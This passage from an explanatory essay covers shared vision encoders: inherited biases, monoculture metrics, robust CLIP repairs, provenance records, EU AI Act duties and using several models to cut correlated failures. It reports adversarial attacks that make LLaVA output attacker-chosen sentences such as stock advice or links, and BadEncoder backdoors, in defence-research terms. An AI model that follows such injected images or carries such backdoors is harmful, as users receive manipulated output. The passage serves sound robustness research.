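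Pretraining that leaves out one kind of example can be harder to correct. Wang and Russakovsky pretrained models on one variety of a category, such as blond hair, then fine-tuned them to recognise a second variety too, such as brown hair, with both counted as "light hair". Raising the omitted variety's share from 10% to 30% made up for the gap in pretraining in 6 of 12 cases with 128 fine-tuning pictures, and in 8 of 12 with 1,024.

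Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues reached a gloomier conclusion because they had frozen layers. Freezing explains only part of the difference, since the fence pattern still had its effect after full fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data probably explains the rest. Nothing in CIFAR-10 trained the network out of using the pattern, whereas Wang and Russakovsky added pictures that contradicted the bias. Salman and colleagues also planted a yellow square in ImageNet's dog pictures, and found that spreading the square evenly over the new training set removed its effect if every layer could change, but not if the encoder was frozen. But a developer can add such counterexamples only after learning what the bias is.

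Pretraining sometimes reduces a bias. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) measured how much models rely on where something appears in a picture. Fine-tuned models relied on position slightly less than models trained from scratch. As in the earring and necklace experiment, the model that learned only from the narrower data showed more bias.

### How the baseline changes the answer

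The homogenization ratio compares systems with a hypothetical set of independent ones. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that this comparison depends on how the analyst decides what independent systems would look like and which systems and test items to include. The ratio's baseline assumes that every picture is equally hard. If some pictures are harder for every system, the systems will fail together more often than the baseline predicts, even if they have nothing in common.

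In the example of the two banks, suppose that a third of the photographs are dim. Each system fails on 30% of the dim photographs and never on the others, so its overall failure rate is still 10%. Within the dim photographs, the two systems' failures are unrelated, so both fail on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of them, or 3% of all photographs. The ratio is again 3, but this time only because of the lighting.

The same two systems get a different ratio if someone changes the mix of test photographs:

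| Share of dim photographs | Each system fails on | Both fail on | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30% | 9% | 1 |
| One third | 10% | 3% | 3 |
| One sixth | 5% | 1.5% | 6 |

Adding easy pictures to a test can therefore double the ratio even if the systems don't change. This is another reason not to compare ratios from different collections, such as the four in the emotion study.

Analysts who allow for difficulty usually have to infer which pictures are hard from the systems' own mistakes. With two systems, every picture is one of four kinds: both fail, only the first fails, only the second fails, or neither fails. An analyst who gave each kind its own difficulty for each system could reproduce any pattern of joint failures exactly, leaving no agreement unexplained. Jo and colleagues prove more generally that, for any number of systems m, a baseline with at most 2ᵐ kinds of item can account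 for all the agreement as if the systems were independent.

Jo and colleagues demonstrated the problem on language models and tabular data, not on images. Among 72 language models answering 14,042 questions, much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared once the baseline allowed questions to differ in difficulty, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative. Analysing only very similar models can also make them look less similar than they are. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models did not seem unusually similar, because the analysis treated the questions they all got wrong as hard. Adding other companies' models showed that some of those questions were hard mainly for OpenAI's, and the excess agreement reappeared.

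Toups and colleagues tried a baseline with hard and easy items on the commercial services they studied. To match the joint failures across all their text, speech and image data, about a quarter of the items had to be roughly 3.5 times as hard as average. The same split would give the two banks a ratio of 3.1. Toups and colleagues considered such values extreme and noted that difficulty can itself result from how people built the models. A blurred photograph is hard for any system, but a well-lit photograph of a dark-skinned face may be hard only for systems whose training pictures included few such faces. Counting that photograph as hard in the baseline would hide the shared weakness the analyst was looking for.

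The cause of the failures matters for choosing a remedy, but it does not change the size of the loss, because 3% of customers have no working bank whether the reason is dim light or a common encoder. If both systems fail because the photographs are too dark, a bank should install a lamp, since it would gain little by switching to another encoder.

Jo and colleagues recommend giving reasons for the choice of baseline, trying several baselines, and investigating when their results differ. For vision systems, an analyst can also partly avoid the problem by measuring difficulty independently, for example with the ten human labels on each FER+ picture, or by changing the component while keeping the test pictures the same. The fence experiment used the second method. It tested both models on the same altered pictures, so the difficulty of the pictures cannot by itself explain why only the model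 pretrained on ImageNet changed its answers.

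## Repairing, tracking and replacing a shared model

A developer who knows about an inherited bias can often remove it by training the model further on the right pictures, but the people who know about a weakness in a shared model are usually not the ones who need to act on it. Lucy Satheesan measured how often OpenCV's face models missed faces, but only the OpenCV project could change the official files. Companies with copies in their products had to hear about the problem, decide whether it affected them, and replace the file or add another check. Their customers then had to install the new version. If any of these steps fails, the weakness stays in the product.

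OpenCV retired its cascades without correcting them. When a publisher does repair a shared model, thousands of products can benefit, which is the main advantage of concentration. If each company had trained its own model, each would have to find and fix that model's weaknesses itself.

### When an encoder can be swapped

Whether a product can use a repaired encoder immediately depends on what its developer trained. In a system that computes g(f(x)), the final part g learned to read the features of the old encoder f. A new encoder f′ works with the same g only if

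f′(x) ≈ f(x) for ordinary pictures x

A new encoder can be as accurate as the old one and still fail this test. The crack detector in the earlier example had weights of 1 and −1 and a constant of −1, so it gave a photograph with the features (3, 1) a score of 1, meaning "crack". Suppose a new encoder extracts the same information but lists the two features in the opposite order, as (1, 3). The score becomes 1 − 3 − 1 = −3, and the detector misses the crack. If a repaired encoder gave (2.9, 1.1), the score would be 0.8 and the old detector would still find the crack.

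Developers who fine-tuned the encoder cannot just swap in the publisher's repaired file, because it lacks what their own training added. They can fine-tune the repaired encoder, if they still have their training images, or repair their own copy. If 500 firms left an encoder frozen and another 500 fine-tuned it, one repair by the publisher could serve the first 500, but each of the others would have to train again. All 1,000 would still have to test their finished products, because even a close replacement changes the features slightly.

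### A robust replacement for CLIP

The most developed repairs of this kind are versions of CLIP that resist adversarial examples. An early method, TeCoA, trained CLIP's image encoder to classify adversarially altered ImageNet images correctly. This made the encoder more robust but also shifted its features. The training controlled only the direction of each feature vector and let its length drift, which matters for systems such as LLaVA because they use both direction and length.

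Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, designed a method called FARE to keep the features in place. It starts from a copy of CLIP's image encoder and adjusts the copy to minimise

Σ max ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖², where the maximum is over all z with |zᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

Here φ₀ is the original encoder, φ is the copy, x is an ordinary picture and z is an altered version of it. For each picture, a ten-step attack searches for the alteration that moves the copy's features furthest from the original encoder's features for the unaltered picture. Training then adjusts the copy to reduce that distance. Because the unaltered picture is one of the permitted versions, the formula also keeps the copy close to the original on ordinary pictures.

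FARE needs no labels and no knowledge of what people will use the encoder for. It can still protect a linear probe, because the probe's score can change only as far as the features allow:

|w · φ(z) − w · φ₀(x)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖

If the weight vector w has norm 2 and the original score is 1, the features must move by at least 0.5 for the answer to change. Training makes these movements small on average for ImageNet pictures, but it does not guarantee a small movement for any particular picture.

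The repair took two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation that went into training CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues made one version with a perturbation budget of 2/255 and another with 4/255. They put each into LLaVA without retraining anything else, and averaged the results of two captioning tests and two question-answering tests:

| Encoder in LLaVA | Unaltered pictures | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
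|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

The attacker in this test knew the whole system, including the new encoder. LLaVA with the original CLIP was almost useless under attack. With the stronger FARE encoder, it kept about a third of its normal performance, but its performance on unaltered pictures fell by about 15%. The same two encoder files also helped OpenFlamingo, which has a different language model, raising its average under the stronger attack from 0.4 to 11.9 and 14.3.

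FARE was more successful against attackers who wanted LLaVA to output an exact sentence, such as advice to sell stocks or a link to a website. All 150 attempts succeeded against the original CLIP, while three succeeded against the weaker FARE encoder and none against the stronger one.

Replacing the encoder also stopped attacks prepared on the old one. Pictures altered to fool OpenFlamingo with the original CLIP reduced LLaVA's captioning score to 25.5 when LLaVA also used the original CLIP. With the weaker FARE encoder, LLaVA scored 115.9 on the same pictures, about normal for that test. However, the replacement encoder is also public, and an attack computed on LLaVA with that encoder lowered the score to 31.0. Schlarmann and colleagues tested transfer only with pictures computed on the original CLIP, so their results don't show how well an attack on one repaired system would work on another,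 which matters once many products have adopted the same replacement.

### What the replacement costs

The repair reduced accuracy much more on some tasks than on others. Schlarmann and colleagues used the encoders to classify pictures from 13 collections not used in the repair. On unaltered pictures, average accuracy fell from 73.1% to 67.0% with the weaker version and 61.1% with the stronger one. For car models, it fell from 77.9% to 70.5% and 63.8%. For satellite pictures of land use, it fell from 62.6% to 25.4% and 18.3%. Guessing among the ten land-use categories would give about 10%.

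This is probably because FARE trained only on ImageNet, so little kept the features of satellite pictures from changing. A firm that maps forests with CLIP could not use this encoder as a drop-in replacement, though a firm that captions holiday photographs might. Repeating the repair with satellite pictures might help, but the forest-mapping firm would have to do that itself.

FARE also slightly increased LLaVA's tendency to report objects that were not in the picture. On a test where higher scores mean fewer such mistakes, LLaVA scored 84.5 with the original encoder and 80.8 and 76.3 with the two replacements.

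FARE can help developers who have changed their encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues suggest applying it after a system is fully trained, which would use the developer's own fine-tuned encoder as φ₀. This should preserve the fine-tuning, but each developer would have to do it separately.

### Stronger encoders that need retraining

*Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) later extended the repair to CLIP's text encoder by applying the FARE formula with small spelling changes instead of altered pixels. This raised accuracy in sorting news articles from 44.5% to 63.3% when an attacker could change one character. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion can use the new text encoder without further training. Each repair protects only its own encoder, so a product that uses both encoders needs two replacement files.

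*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) fine-tuned CLIP on altered web pictures paired with their captions, and reports better robustness than earlier methods that used ImageNet. One such encoder averaged 56.1% on unaltered pictures from 14 collections and about 34% under the stronger of two attacks. These figures are not comparable with FARE's because the budget for altering pictures was only 1/255.

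Training for robustness from the start gives much larger gains. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a new encoder, ΔCLIP, on altered web pictures and their captions. On ImageNet, it was right 74.8% of the time on unaltered pictures and 60.0% under an attack at 4/255, compared with 70.8% and 35.4% for the stronger FARE encoder. The comparison is not quite even, because ΔCLIP is a larger network and had far more training data. Wang and colleagues estimate that adversarial training often adds five to ten times the normal computation.

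The ΔCLIP paper describes its models as drop-in replacements "in many cases", but this does not mean a developer can put ΔCLIP into an existing copy of LLaVA. The paper's version of LLaVA was newly trained on ΔCLIP's features. A developer can use that version in place of the old LLaVA, but anyone with a custom system built on CLIP would have to retrain the parts that take CLIP's features as input.

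Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that this trade-off is hard to avoid because an encoder that must stay close to CLIP's features can gain only limited robustness. They trained LLaVA with robust encoders that did not have this constraint. Under strong attacks, its captioning scores were on average 28 points higher than with swapped-in encoders such as FARE's, and its question-answering accuracy was 11.7% higher. Training the rest of LLaVA on altered pictures as well raised captioning scores by another 1.9 points and question-answering accuracy by another 4.3%.

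The order of repairs matters. When Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA on altered pictures without first replacing its ordinary CLIP encoder, the model got worse on both altered and unaltered pictures. Wang and colleagues tried the same thing, and their model did not work at all. A firm that builds on image-and-language models may therefore be unable to repair its own system until someone publishes a robust encoder.

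A defence that takes fewer resources is to change each picture at random before the encoder receives it. Malik and colleagues found that this raised an ordinary LLaVA's performance under attack from almost nothing to roughly the level of robust models. Their attacker knew the model completely but did not know about the random changes. An attacker who knew about them could compute alterations that still work after many such changes, as McCoyd and Wagner did for the effects of a tablet and webcam.

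### Secure fine-tuning

Developers who cannot wait for the publisher can try to repair their own system. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) designed one such method, Gen-AF, in *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*. Some of them had also created AdvEncoder, one of the attacks Gen-AF defends against.

Simpler measures did not work well against the AdvEncoder attack. In tests of 19 ways of degrading the images given to a traffic-sign system, including blur, noise and compression, AdvEncoder still succeeded more than 40% of the time even at the highest setting. Removing 60% of the encoder's parameters lowered accuracy by nearly 30 percentage points and barely weakened the attack. Adversarial training of the final layer alone left average attack success above 50%, because the attacker still knew the frozen encoder.

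Gen-AF trains the whole system in two stages. In the first, it alters the developer's pictures and trains the system to classify them correctly. The encoder's parameters change in steps 50 times smaller than those of the final part, so that the encoder keeps what it learned in pretraining. An extra term in the training formula keeps the distances between different pictures' features similar before and after the alterations.

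In the second stage, Gen-AF disturbs each layer's parameters in turn and measures how much worse the system performs on altered pictures. It freezes the 80% of layers that matter most for robustness and trains the remaining 20% on ordinary pictures to recover accuracy. When the researchers unfroze more layers, accuracy rose but robustness generally fell. This suggests developers who fine-tune a robust encoder in the usual way may undo part of the repair.

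Zhou and colleagues tested ten kinds of small encoder, each pretrained on two datasets, on six tasks against five attacks, for a total of 600 combinations. Averaged over the six tasks, accuracy under attack ranged from 59% to 90%, depending on the encoder and attack. Some individual results were far lower. One system's accuracy fell from 84% on unaltered pictures to 14% under an attack called PAP.

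Gen-AF's effect on accuracy with ordinary pictures also varied. One encoder's accuracy fell from 83% to 61% on photographs of ten kinds of object, while another's rose from 77% to 91% on animals. A developer would therefore have to test Gen-AF on their own product before relying on it.

Zhou and colleagues found that the method also weakened backdoors in two encoders compromised by the BadEncoder attack. The attack's success rate fell from 98.6% to 3.2% for traffic signs, but only from 99.1% to 30.7% for house numbers.

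### The "zero-sacrifice" defence

In February 2026, Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, proposed a defence called ZePAD that combines three encoders. Two are public encoders pretrained by different methods, which the developer fine-tunes on altered pictures. The developer trains the third on the task's own unaltered pictures. Each encoder has its own classifier, and the system weights their answers by confidence:

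cᵢ = mᵢ · e^(3(mᵢ − 0.5)) and weight of classifier i = cᵢ / (c₁ + c₂ + c₃)

Here mᵢ is the highest probability that classifier i gives to any category. If the three values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the first classifier gets 70% of the total weight. The idea is that the third encoder will be most confident about ordinary pictures and the other two about altered ones.

The confidence rule contributes less than the extra encoders. In one test, averaging the three answers gave 75.8% accuracy under attack, compared with 77.7% with the rule.

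Lei and colleagues tested the defence mainly against AdvEncoder. These are the average accuracies under attack across 11 kinds of encoder, all pretrained on CIFAR-10:

| Task | No defence | Defence tuned on the task | Defence tuned once, on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten kinds of object | 52.0% | 73.1% | 73.2% |
| Animals | 54.2% | 88.5% | 73.9% |
| Traffic signs | 17.2% | 74.9% | 55.0% |
| 20 ImageNet categories | 33.2% | 62.5% | 51.3% |
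| House numbers | 13.1% | 87.0% | 59.5% |

The last column tests the paper's claim that one round of adversarial tuning can serve many tasks. The tuning helped with every task, but it lost more than a third of the gain on house numbers.

"Zero-sacrifice" is a slight overstatement. Average accuracy on unaltered pictures stayed about the same for two tasks and rose by 10 to 28 percentage points for the other four, but some individual systems lost up to 3.8 points. The undefended system had only one encoder, and much of the gain probably came from adding another that had trained on the task's own pictures. When the researchers removed the added encoder in one test, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 84.5%, slightly below the undefended system's 85.0%.

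Lei and colleagues also wrongly report that Gen-AF lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 81.99% to 68.69%. In Zhou and colleagues' results, the 81.99% is for an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 and the 68.69% is for one pretrained on ImageNet. Gen-AF raised the ImageNet encoder's accuracy from 62.81% to 68.69%. ZePAD still did better in that comparison, with 82.07% on ordinary pictures, and with 73.26% under AdvEncoder against Gen-AF's 62.28%.

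ZePAD took about 30% more time per picture and used more than twice the memory. This overhead is modest for small encoders on a fast graphics processor, but it could matter on a phone.

Neither method was tested against an attacker who had fully adapted to it, which is the biggest gap in the evidence for both. Zhou and colleagues assumed that attackers knew at most the public encoder and its training data. Lei and colleagues tested attackers who knew both of ZePAD's public encoders. Average accuracy under those attacks was between 52% and 89%, depending on the task. They did not report an attack on the complete system, including its private third encoder and its confidence rule. An attacker who knew the rule could try to make the unprotected third encoder confidently wrong, because the rule gives that encoder more weight when it is confident.

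Both studies also relied on attacks that apply the same change to every picture. Against fully fine-tuned systems, an older attack of this kind was much less effective than Zheng and colleagues' attack, which computes a separate change for each picture. The accuracies reported for Gen-AF and ZePAD are therefore best read as measures of protection against low-effort, ready-made attacks.

### Finding out who needs the repair

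Developers benefit from a repair only if they learn about it, and a publisher usually cannot tell them because it has no list of users. In *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance*, Wang, Norozi Iranzad and colleagues (2024) propose machine-readable records that list the models and datasets used to build each model, along with their versions. If someone reported a problem with one model, a program could use these records to find everything built on it and warn the owners.

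LLaMA-VID, which writes captions for short videos, was built from several open models. Models of this kind often combine encoders and classifiers that were themselves derived from a long series of earlier models. The developer of a captioning app might know the name of the finished model but not the name of an image encoder several steps back.

The second example shows that tracing these links by hand is slow. Wang and colleagues started from PLIP, a model that relates images of human tissue to text, and found four published medical models that used it. They had to read papers and technical reports in many formats. Each downstream model took at least two hours, and the whole search took more than 60 hours.

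Wang and colleagues looked for legal and ethical problems rather than recognition errors. PLIP was trained on pictures from Twitter, which later changed its terms for using data. It was also trained on 32,000 pictures from LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion in which Stanford researchers later found hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. Wang and colleagues warn that PLIP's training data might have included some of these images. This is unlikely based on the numbers alone, because if 1,000 of the five billion pictures were illegal, a random sample of 32,000 would contain 0.006 of them on average. The example still shows that a problem may be discovered only after other people have built on a model in good faith.

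Provenance records depend on what developers declare. Hugging Face has begun to show family trees for models, but many of the models that Laufer and colleagues studied there had no model card. Wang and colleagues had published just over 50 records by late 2024, covering a tiny fraction of the models on the site. A record shows only that a model has a certain ancestor, so the model's owner still has to test whether it inherited the ancestor's weakness.

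Software companies already use a similar record called a bill of materials, which lists the components of a program. Of the two main formats, CycloneDX added machine-learning models in 2023, and SPDX added sections for AI models and datasets in 2024. To be useful here, a bill of materials has to list the trained parameters separately from the software that runs them. An entry for "OpenCV" would not show whether a product loads the default face file, and a product that had copied the file's numbers into its own code would have no such entry. The list also needs to name the model that a converted or fine-tuned file came from, because the new file's hash no longer matches the original's.

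### How long flawed models stay in use

Few studies measure how long people keep using flawed vision models, and the available evidence is mostly about datasets. Wang and colleagues point to Labeled Faces in the Wild, a 2007 face dataset with known privacy and consent problems, which was still downloaded more than 3,000 times in one month of 2024. Many of those people may only have wanted to compare a new system with older results, so the download figure does not show how many products use the dataset. The publishers of two other datasets, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, withdrew them, but derived models and datasets remained online.

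Harvey showed in 2010 how to hide a face from OpenCV's face detection cascade, and OpenCV kept the cascade in its main library for another 16 years.

Even fairly prompt updating leaves a shared weakness in place for years. Suppose 40% of all systems use a flawed encoder and half of the remaining users replace it each year. After three years,

0.4 × 0.5³ = 0.05

so 5% of all systems still have the flaw. With the invented costs and rewards used earlier, that is the share at which an attack stops being profitable. Once someone has published the weakness, however, attackers no longer need to pay to find it, so the old version could stay worth attacking for much longer.

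### Who has a legal duty to act

The European Union's AI Act places most duties on the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that sells it under its own name. The Act's high-risk list includes software that monitors exams for cheating, so a company that sells such software is responsible for the whole system, including any face detector it downloaded. Under Article 25, a firm can also become the provider by putting its name on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or giving another AI system a new, high-risk purpose.

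Article 25 also requires a component supplier and the provider to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. If an exam company buys a face detector, the agreement could require the seller to report newly found weaknesses and supply corrected versions. The Act does not set a deadline for such repairs, so the two companies negotiate the terms.

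This duty does not apply to people who publish components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. OpenCV's face files would be exempt. Most stand-alone image encoders probably would be too, because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines apply the term "general-purpose" mainly to large models that generate text, speech, pictures or video. The Act only encourages open-source publishers to provide documentation such as model cards. A company that builds on an exempt encoder therefore has to watch for weaknesses itself and has no right under Article 25 to the publisher's help. The exemption may not apply if the licence restricts how people may use the model, even if anyone can download it.

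These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments passed that year postponed them. Article 25 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses on the high-risk list, such as exam monitoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Until then, a buyer who wants a supplier to report and repair weaknesses has to get that in the contract.

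## When using several different models reduces the risk

A firm that cannot count on a supplier to repair a model can avoid depending on that model alone. If there is diversity across an industry, with different products using different models, a weakness in one model affects only some products. A single product can also have redundancy, with several models checking the same image so that one can catch what another misses.

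Take three models that each fail on 2% of occasions, and suppose that their failures are unrelated:

| Arrangement | Average share failing | Standard deviation | Chance that everything fails at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model in every product | 2% | 0.14 | 2% |
| One model per product, a third of use each | 2% | 0.081 | 0.0008% |
| Majority vote of all three in every product | 0.12% | 0.034 | 0.12% |

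Using different models in different products doesn't change the average customer's failure rate, which stays at 2%. A majority vote of the three models fails much less often, because at least two have to be wrong at once. But if every product uses the same vote, they all fail whenever it does, which is about 150 times as likely as all three models failing at once. An industry that could survive anything except a total failure might reasonably prefer to have different products use different models.

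### Voting rules

Suppose a product has two detectors, A and B, that each miss 5% of people and raise a false alarm on 1% of empty pictures. If their errors have correlation r, the chance that both miss the same person is

m² + r·m(1 − m)

where m is the 5% miss rate. Putting 1% in place of m gives the chance that both raise a false alarm on the same empty picture. With r = 0.3 for both kinds of error, the results are:

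| Rule | People missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Use A alone | 5% | 1% |
| Report a person if either detector does | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Report a person only if both do | 8.3% | 0.3% |

The "either" rule, which accepts a detection from either model, suits a machine that must stop when someone comes near. The "both" rule, which requires the two models to agree, suits an alarm that sends out a guard each time it goes off. The filters that some developers ran after OpenCV's cascade followed the "both" rule. A majority vote of three detectors can reduce both missed detections and false alarms, but it helps little if the detectors' errors are strongly correlated, as Viola and Jones found with their three detectors.

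### What makes vision models fail differently

In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) compared a standard ImageNet classifier, ResNet-50, with models that differed from it in increasingly fundamental ways. For each pair, they measured the share of pictures that exactly one of the two models got right. This share was smallest when only the random starting values differed. It grew as they changed the training settings, then the architecture, then the training objective (the task the model learns from), and finally the training data. They used only models with 74% to 78% accuracy, so the differences did not arise just because one model was better.

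There is less evidence for the last two steps. The study had 51 models with changed settings but only two that changed the objective and kept the same data. Many of the 12 models trained on other data also had a different objective, and the pairs that differed most tended to differ in both data and objective.

One of the study's results gives a rough upper limit on r. ResNet-50 was 76.5% accurate and ALIGN, a model trained on captioned web pictures, was 75.5% accurate. Together they reached 83.4%. If the combination is seldom right when both models are wrong, both were wrong on at most about 16.6% of the pictures. Unrelated models would both be wrong on 0.235 × 0.245 = 5.8%. Dividing the difference by the product of the two standard deviations gives

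r ≤ (0.166 − 0.058) / 0.182 ≈ 0.59

The models trained on different data also had different strengths. A small CLIP model did better than ResNet-50 on man-made objects but worse on nature. Combining a CLIP model that was only 63.3% accurate with a ResNet-50 raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.2% to 77.7%. Models that differed only in architecture also had some separate strengths, but these were not tied to particular categories.

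Changing the architecture alone can leave the worst shared failures in place. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) tested ten architectures on a hyperspectral image, which records many wavelengths of light at each pixel. The architectures differed widely in accuracy, yet all ten mislabelled the same 1,779 pixels, nearly all from two classes. The average overlap between two models' errors was 0.47, but it was 0.54 among the four strongest, so picking the best models for a vote would have increased the overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern for text, where more accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often, as did models from the same developer.

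The best recent evidence on training objectives compares models' features, not their errors. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024) compared 64 vision models on 23 image datasets. Models trained on captioned images had the most similar features, whatever their architecture or training data. A firm that replaces CLIP with another caption-trained encoder may therefore gain less diversity than one that switches to DINO. But objective and data overlapped here too, because only caption-trained models had used the largest datasets.

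The same study suggests that there are fewer dissimilar models to choose from for specialised products. Many pairs of accurate models had quite different features on broad image collections such as ImageNet, but the accurate models all had similar features on collections with a single kind of subject.

Direct measurements of r come from models that answer questions about pictures. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 17 of them from eight families. Models in a family share their architecture, training data and pretraining method. On about 20,000 questions, the correlation between two models' results averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. These figures cannot separate the effects of architecture, data and method, but they are the type of correlation used in the variance formula. Averaged over all pairs, r is about 0.55, so using all 17 models equally reduces variance less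 than using two independent models would.

Models' errors resemble other models' errors more than they resemble people's. *LAION-C* (2025) compared people and models on pictures meant to differ from the models' training data. It used error consistency, κ, which is 0 if two observers are both right or both wrong on the same pictures only as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they always are. When both observers have the same error rate, κ equals r. The values ranged from 0.15 to 0.45.

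These estimates can go into the variance formula. The last column shows how much of the standard deviation remains if use is split evenly between two systems instead of all going to one:

| Pair | Estimated r | Standard deviation left |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and ALIGN | At most about 0.6 | At most 89% |
| Two question-answering models, same family | 0.67 | 91% |
| Two question-answering models, different families | 0.53 | 87% |
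| A vision model and a person | 0.15 to 0.45 | 76% to 85% |

The formula assumes that both models in a pair have the same error rate, which is only roughly true of these pairs. The models also failed far more than 2% of the time, and some of the correlation comes from pictures that are hard for all models. A firm with more accurate detectors would have to measure its own r.

Correlated errors can make a vote less accurate than the best model in it. On 2.5% of Bugaud's questions, the best single model was usually right but the majority was wrong, and a vote weighted by accuracy got all of these questions wrong. Five of the 17 models were from the Qwen2.5-VL family. With a correlation of 0.67, their five votes carry about as much information as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.67) = 1.4 independent votes. Giving each family a single vote corrected the answer on 26% of these questions but lowered accuracy by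 1.5 points on the much larger group of easy ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

### Attacks on several models at once

An attacker who knows that a product uses several models can look for one change to an image that fools all of them, for example by lowering the sum of their scores for the right answer. Using different models makes this harder, but less than one might expect.

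In the earlier example, a calculated change to a picture's colour values moved a feature 388 times as far as random noise did. Suppose an attacker must move a feature in each of two models whose responses to the picture are unrelated. For about half of the colour values, the same change works against both models. If the attacker changes only those values, each feature moves half as far as in an attack on one model, or 194 times as far as under random noise. With ten unrelated models, each feature moves about a quarter as far as in an attack on one model.

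Real models have overlapping weaknesses, which makes the attacker's job easier, as Huang and colleagues showed by attacking a pool of CLIP encoders. Encoders from different families share fewer weaknesses, but the attackers who had little success against programs built on DINOv2 had not included DINOv2 when they computed their attack. A firm that measures r only on ordinary pictures can badly overestimate how well a vote will withstand an attack designed to defeat it.

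### When a better shared model leaves firms worse off

Firms usually choose a model for its own accuracy, without considering how its errors relate to those of other firms' models. Kleinberg and Raghavan show, in a mathematical model of hiring, that this can leave every firm worse off even without an attack or other shock.

Two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm available to both. The evaluators are equally accurate and make independent errors. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. Each firm then hires its highest-ranked candidate still available.

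The argument depends on two assumptions about these rankings. One is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is better, on average, than the second candidate on that list. The firm that hires second therefore has a reason to prefer a new ranking to the next name on its rival's list. The other assumption is that the firm that hires second has better candidates left to choose from when its rival used a less accurate ranking.

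If the algorithm is exactly as accurate as the evaluators and one firm uses it, the other does better with its own evaluator. As the algorithm improves, it reaches a point where the other firm would do equally well with either. At that point, two firms that both use the algorithm do only as well as a firm that uses its evaluator against a rival with the algorithm. That firm would do better if its rival also used an evaluator, because the rival would leave better candidates behind. Both firms would therefore gain by giving up the algorithm together. But if the algorithm improves slightly more, each firm does best by using it, whatever the other does.

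The loss from sharing an algorithm can be small. It was about 4% in one example with three candidates. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average result fell only from 0.552 to 0.551. The assumptions can also fail. In one standard model of ranking, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and in an example with 15 candidates, a firm did better by using the same ranking as its rival.

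The theorem doesn't apply directly to most detectors, because they don't compete for what they find. One shop's camera detecting a face doesn't stop the next shop's camera from detecting it. However, the conflict between private and shared interests still arises when there is an attacker. A firm that adopts a popular model keeps the benefit of its accuracy, but makes the model a more attractive target for everyone who uses it. With the invented costs used earlier, the firm that pushes a model past 5% of use makes it worth attacking, which puts all the model's other users at risk.

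### Replies to three objections

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan reply to objections about exclusion, agency and information. They focus on hiring, and some of their replies work less well for security cameras and face checks.

Using different models can reduce the number of people excluded from a service when the service has no fixed number of places. A bank's face check has no such limit, so if two banks' detection systems fail on different customers, fewer people end up with no working bank than if both fail on the same customers. Hiring is different. Some object that a person rejected by one shared algorithm has nowhere else to go, but Hedden and Raghavan answer that a fixed number of jobs leaves the same number of people without one, whichever algorithms the firms use. With three candidates, two jobs and random rankings, each candidate has a one in three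 chance of being left out, whether the firms share an algorithm or use different ones. Hedden and Raghavan recognise that this argument does not apply when the number of people left out can vary, as with film awards, where every jury could choose the same actor.

One worry about agency is that a single algorithm gives everyone one target to game. One reply is that a candidate facing many algorithms can pick one and game that. The same reasoning applies well to security. Suppose each of ten models has an independent 10% chance of a weakness that a burglar can use. If every building uses the same model, there is a 10% chance that the burglar can get into all of them, and otherwise the burglar can get into none. If the buildings use all ten models, the chance that at least one is open rises to 65%, although the chance that all are open is almost zero. Using several models therefore protects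 against someone who wants to disable every camera, but it can help someone who needs to get into only one building.

Another suggestion is to average many algorithms into one, because a candidate who really improves will score better on all of them, while a trick may work on only one. But a burglar trying to fool a vision system has no honest way to improve, and can compute a change designed to fool the averaged algorithm.

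The information objection is that separate algorithms together contain more information than a single one does. Hedden and Raghavan accept this but point out that a shared algorithm can average the others. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that shared such an average hired the best people, firms with separate algorithms did nearly as well, and firms that shared one ordinary algorithm did worst. For detection, this supports using the same combined vote of several models in every product, although all the products would then share the vote's remaining failures. Hedden and Raghavan also note that building and maintaining every algorithm in the average may cost too much.

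If everyone learns from the same results, an unlucky start can lead them all to abandon a good option. Groups that learn separately are less likely to all make that mistake. Something similar could happen in computer vision if one encoder took an early lead and the whole industry stopped testing others.

### What several models can gain from one dataset

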